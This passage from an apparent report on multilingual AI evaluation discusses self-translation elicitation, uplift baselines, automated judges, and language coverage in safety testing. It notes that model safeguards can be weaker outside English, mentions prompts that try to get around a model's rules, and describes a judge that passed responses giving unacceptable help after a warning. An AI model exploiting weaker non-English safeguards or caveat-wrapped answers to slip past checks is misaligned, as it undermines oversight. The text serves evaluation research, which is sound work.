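The evaluator therefore needs comparisons, such as one copy of the model trained on the same number of examples in English and another trained on examples in L with the right format but poor solutions. Only improvement beyond that of both copies would suggest that good examples in L had brought out an ability. It would also help to repeat the experiment in a language the model almost certainly doesn't know, where a few examples should improve its performance very little.

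To give an idea of the scale, *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 1,000 reasoning traces in each language, either translated from English or written in that language by DeepSeek-R1. For telling unused ability from missing ability, it would be better to start with a model that already does the task well in English, because training a base model also has to teach it to follow requests and write long traces.

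The evidence for Swahili so far points to missing knowledge, at least in small models. In experiments by Lasbordes and colleagues, a model trained on about 500,000 translated examples did far better on the Swahili tests than the same model trained only on English ones. But a few hundred translated examples might have achieved some of that gain. Lundin and colleagues found that a model with further pretraining on African languages was a better starting point for Swahili maths than one with instruction tuning alone. If the model had mainly needed practice in following instructions, the extra pretraining should have mattered less.

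### The model and the system around it

Someone could object that adding a translation step creates a different system, so its score isn't evidence about the model alone. Mahran describes two ways to draw the boundary. If the bare model is being tested, its parameters define it, and a prompt or tool output is another input. If the deployed system is being tested, it includes the prompt template, scaffold and tools, so changing any of them produces a different system.

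The objection is weak against self-translation when we are assessing the bare model, since the same parameters translate the question and answer it. But it is right about the deployed system. In the invented example, a chat app that sends questions in L straight to the model answers 40% of them correctly. Its users don't benefit from the 55% that an app with a translation step would get.

The usual reply is that evaluators routinely allow scaffolding. METR asks them to provide the best available scaffold and tools, because users may try many approaches and someone who steals a model can modify it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that match both the abilities of potential misusers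 and the expected use of the model. The institute's examples include scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. It would be odd to allow all of these but not an instruction to translate the question.

This reply justifies including translation in a test, but not crediting the model with everything the system can do. If a model multiplies large numbers perfectly with a calculator, that doesn't show it can do so without one. Similarly, the 70% with external translation belongs to the model and the translator together. It's the right number for predicting what a person with a translation app could achieve, but not for judging how well the model understands L.

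On Mahran's account, fine-tuning changes the parameters and so creates a different model, while self-translation leaves them alone. So anyone who rejects self-translation because it changes the system should have stronger doubts about fine-tuning, which Hofstätter and colleagues consider the most trustworthy method. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability likewise covers only what prompts can bring out. A reasoning model that translates the question in its own trace has no separate translation step to object to.

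Evaluators should report exactly what they tested. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and state the test conditions. In its guidelines, NAAIMES asks evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. In an example protocol, METR (2024) suggests asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. If adding "translate the question into English first" to the prompt would raise a score from 40% to 55%, the evaluator has more elicitation to do.

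Published research often omits more basic information. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the full texts of papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without such details, a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test configuration. For a test in an under-trained language, the configuration also includes the languages of the instructions, the reasoning trace and the answer, and the source of any translation.

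## Language coverage in capability and safety testing

An accurate test score can still mislead people, because the same score may be too high for one purpose and too low for another. In the invented scores, the English result was 48 points above what ordinary users of L receive, while the result from prompting directly in L was 30 points below what the model can do for anyone with a translation app.

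On a real test, DeepSeek-V3.1 also scored much higher in Yoruba with the translation prompt than with direct prompting. A company planning a chatbot for Yoruba speakers should use the direct-prompting score, unless its app adds the translation prompt. But an evaluator checking for a dangerous ability would greatly underestimate the model by using that score, since anyone can translate a question into English for free.

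Overstated scores mostly harm people who rely on the model in L and get worse answers than they expect, while understated scores can make a model look too weak to be dangerous.

### Knowledge recorded mainly in other languages

English tests can understate a model's ability too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) raises this possibility for tests of whether models could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, points out that technical knowledge is spread across sources and communities in many languages, so a model may be able to draw on knowledge that an English-only test misses.

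This could happen in two ways. The model may have learned a fact from Japanese manuals and be unable to recall it when the question is in English. Or it could answer in English, but nobody who wrote the English test knew to ask. Translating an English test into Japanese would help only with questions already in the test.

The Frontier Model Forum gives no measurements, so it's unclear how often either problem occurs. Culture-bound tasks provide some evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on everyday questions from around the world after they were translated into English. But results from questions about topics such as festival flowers may not carry over to engineering questions. A better test would use questions that Japanese engineers wrote from Japanese sources, and give the model both the originals and careful English translations. If the model did equally well on both, evaluators could keep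 testing in English and only widen the range of questions.

### Which languages to test

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and public tests of CBRN and advanced cyber abilities are mostly in English. Since nobody can test every language in depth, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers:

- **High-priority languages** get full capability tests. Evaluators choose them by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse a model, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
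- **Additional languages** get basic capability tests.
- **Low-resource languages** get a minimum safety check and some targeted research.

Safeguards can be weaker outside English, so the Forum recommends testing them in more languages, including languages that few people use with the model.

Testing even ten languages takes a lot of work. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around a model's rules.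 People and an automated judge decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category. One model officially supports many languages, while English is the only language listed for the other. A fixed set of tiers could therefore suit one model but not another. Evaluators could start from the Forum's tiers and move a language up if a quick check shows that a particular model handles it unusually badly.

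### Tests written by native speakers

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends tests that native speakers write from scratch. Translated English tests can have unnatural wording, and they leave out harms that have no English equivalent.

Even a good translation can make a test question invalid if the intended users live in a different country. The Canadian team in the joint exercise graded Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in his work expired at the start of 2016, so for these users the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law.

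However, if native-written tests use different questions for each language, evaluators can't compare the scores directly. Careful English translations of these questions would let evaluators compare a model's scores on the same questions in both languages. They would also show whether the model does better in English on questions that weren't originally written in English, which few of the translation studies have tested.

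Writing new questions also makes it less likely that the model has seen them. Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones. If an English question was in the training data, a model might recall the answer to its Telugu translation without being able to work it out.

Tests of dangerous abilities need writers and graders with native fluency and expertise in a field such as chemistry, and few people have both. Export controls may limit who can see the questions, and sending them to a translation service could leak sensitive information. With self-translation, the questions never have to leave the system that runs the model.

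### Comparing users with and without the model

For dangerous abilities, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Evaluators therefore need a baseline that reflects the person's expertise, time, tools and other resources. The Forum also recommends setting this baseline separately for each language, taking into account what people can find by searching the web in that language.

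A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose three groups of equally skilled people attempt the same difficult technical tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each group completes.

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only in L | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Works in L with a translator | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Works in English | 30 | 50 | 20 |

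The model's uplift is 15 points for people who work only in L and 20 points for people who work in English. People who work only in L complete half as many tasks with the model, but they also find less without it, because there is less on the web in L. Their uplift is therefore more than half as large.

The translator should be available in both conditions. If an evaluator compared people who had the model and a translator with people who had neither, the apparent uplift would be $45 - 10 = 35$ points. Fifteen of those points come from the translator, which lets people read English web pages even without the model. A baseline built only from web searches in L would likewise overstate the model's uplift for anyone who has a translation app.

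The Forum notes that the same response may be more dangerous in a country with few controls on access to biological materials.

### Automated judges

Many tests use a language model to grade responses, because people can't read thousands of them in every language. In the joint exercise, human annotators graded the responses too, so Vij and colleagues could measure how often the human and automated grades differed.

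| Language | Judge and people disagreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | 10.6 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Korean | 6.7 |

The rate was no higher than 5% in the other four languages, including Swahili, so the judge's reliability doesn't simply follow the amount of text in a language. Cantonese also had a low rate, but it was tested on only 148 of the 699 prompts. Those prompts left out attempts to get around the rules, the category with the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

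The judge and the human annotator usually disagreed when a response began with a warning and then gave unacceptable help. In one case, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a man they named. The model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because it was factual and included a warning. The human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

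The rate of disagreement alone doesn't show how far the judge's overall result is off. Let $J$ be the percentage of responses that the judge accepts and $H$ the percentage that people accept. If $a$ is the percentage that only the judge accepts and $b$ the percentage that only people accept, then

$$H = J - a + b$$

and the rate of disagreement is $a + b$. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of responses and disagrees with people on 19%. If the errors are evenly split, people also accept 85%. If every error is a bad response that the judge let through, people accept only 66%. The most common error in the exercise was of this kind, so the judge probably made the models look safer than they were.

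An error of that size could hide the effect an evaluator is trying to measure. When humans graded the answers, both models scored within about 10% to 15% of their English results in every language. A judge that is off by several points in Japanese but hardly at all in Swahili could therefore rank the languages incorrectly.

However, some of the disagreement may come from the human annotators. Most languages had few annotators, and some changed their minds when they reread a response. If the Japanese annotators were stricter than the Swahili ones, the judge would seem worse in Japanese even if it were equally accurate in both languages. The exercise also used one judge and mostly a single run per language, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for other judges.

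Translating responses into English might help a judge that reads a language badly, but it can also hide faults. One of the models was asked in Telugu about someone's parents and replied in a mix of Telugu and English, changing the subject to the actress Reese Witherspoon. The annotators found the Telugu part incomprehensible, yet their estimated English translation consists mostly of ordinary sentences about her. A judge that saw only the translation might think the model wrote passable Telugu.

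Nonsensical responses also make safety results harder to interpret. A garbled response is harmless, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave in a language it writes well. The annotators added a "not applicable" label partly for such cases, and Vij and colleagues recommend separate labels for gibberish, irrelevant responses and mixed languages.

They conclude that an automated judge can be a useful starting point but still needs human oversight. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking a judge separately in each language and culture before relying on it. This takes a lot of human grading. An early study of the problem, *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), used more than 20,000 human judgements to check automated ones across eight languages and three tasks.

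### Translation quality as a cheap substitute

A cheaper approach is to test how well a model translates a language and use the result to predict how well it does other tasks in that language. Translation tests already exist for about 200 languages, and a program can score them.

In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters translate sentences from English into other languages. They scored the translations in seven ways, then checked whether the models also scored higher on nine other tests in the languages with better translations.

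The main results are for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The median correlation was 0.91 with xCOMET, a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations, and 0.79 with BLEU. The correlation also depended on the test. The table gives medians across translation metrics and sentence collections.

| Test | What it measures | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.87 |
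| Belebele | Understanding a short passage | 0.83 |
| MGSM | Maths | 0.72 |
| INCLUDE | Knowledge and reasoning in local contexts | 0.62 |

Translation quality accounts for only about 38% of the variation between languages on INCLUDE (the square of the correlation). It is therefore a weaker guide to local knowledge, which is also what translated English tests are most likely to miss.

Some of the higher correlations may be inflated because the study uses a version of HellaSwag that was machine-translated into 30 languages. In languages that are hard to translate into, Phi-4 would translate badly, but the test questions would also contain more errors, which would lower its score. Its translation quality and test score would then both be low even if it understood the language quite well. Other correlations are based on very few languages, in some cases only three.

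The direction of translation is another problem, because translating from English into L tests how well a model writes L, while answering a multiple-choice question mostly requires reading it. Models tend to read under-trained languages better than they write them, so a model may understand more Marathi than a poor translation into Marathi suggests. Kang and colleagues found the very close match with maths accuracy using translation into English.

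Translation into English is also more useful for predicting what a translation pivot can achieve. Evaluators can roughly estimate a model's score after self-translation by multiplying the share of questions it translates well enough by its accuracy in English, even for a language that has no capability test.

A correlation alone can't provide such an estimate, because it shows only which languages tend to do better or worse. If a scoring fault lowered every language's result by 20 points, the correlation would stay the same. Issaka and colleagues also turned off reasoning modes and had the models answer MGSM without showing any working, so the relationship could differ for models as people now use them.

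They recommend translation tests only as a first screen to find the languages that need proper testing, which seems reasonable. They also suggest that the method could cover thousands of languages, but this would require trusted translations that don't yet exist for most of them. The neural measures are probably least reliable in the same languages, because they were trained on few human ratings there.

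### What one developer reports

The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, type of harm, elicitation method and disagreement between graders, and by dialect or script where those matter. Developers' published results can be much less detailed.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global-MMLU over 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on MILU over ten Indian languages and English. The multilingual performance section doesn't give scores for individual languages. It states that the model ran at its highest effort setting without tools, but not which language the instructions or the reasoning were in. An outside reader therefore can't tell how well the model does in Chichewa or whether translation would help.

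The company's tests of responses to harmful requests cover Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, all of which have plenty of training text. Across them, 94.67% of responses were harmless without product instructions, and 99.53% were harmless in the chat app. Reporting both numbers helps separate the model's behaviour from the effect of the product's instructions. This is close to the Forum's advice to test the model and the deployed product separately.

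But the combined figure is an average, so it could hide a much weaker result in one language. A table listing the seven languages separately would show any such result.

### Matching the comparison to the question

A health ministry choosing a chatbot and a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may need different test results for the same model. The ministry has to test the languages its patients use, in the app they will use, because neither an English score nor a translation score can show what answers those patients will get. The developer can often learn more about the most the model can do from a hard English test than from the same test translated into 40 languages. It should then put its remaining resources into questions originally written in other languages, in fields where much of the knowledge is in those languages, and test safeguards separately in many languages.

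| Evaluator's question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| How well does a product serve people who use L? | The same questions in L and in English, in the product with its usual settings |
| Does the model have ability in L that it isn't using? | Direct prompting and self-translation, both starting from the question in L |
| How much does the model help someone who has a translator? | People with the translator and the model, and similar people with only the translator |
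| Do English tests miss knowledge from other languages? | Native-written questions and careful English translations of them |
| Do safeguards work as well in L as in English? | Native speakers' grades for equivalent requests in both languages, with and without the product's protections |
| Can an automated judge grade responses in L? | The judge's decisions and those of several native speakers on the same responses |
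| Which languages should be tested first? | The model's translation quality in each language, both into and out of English |
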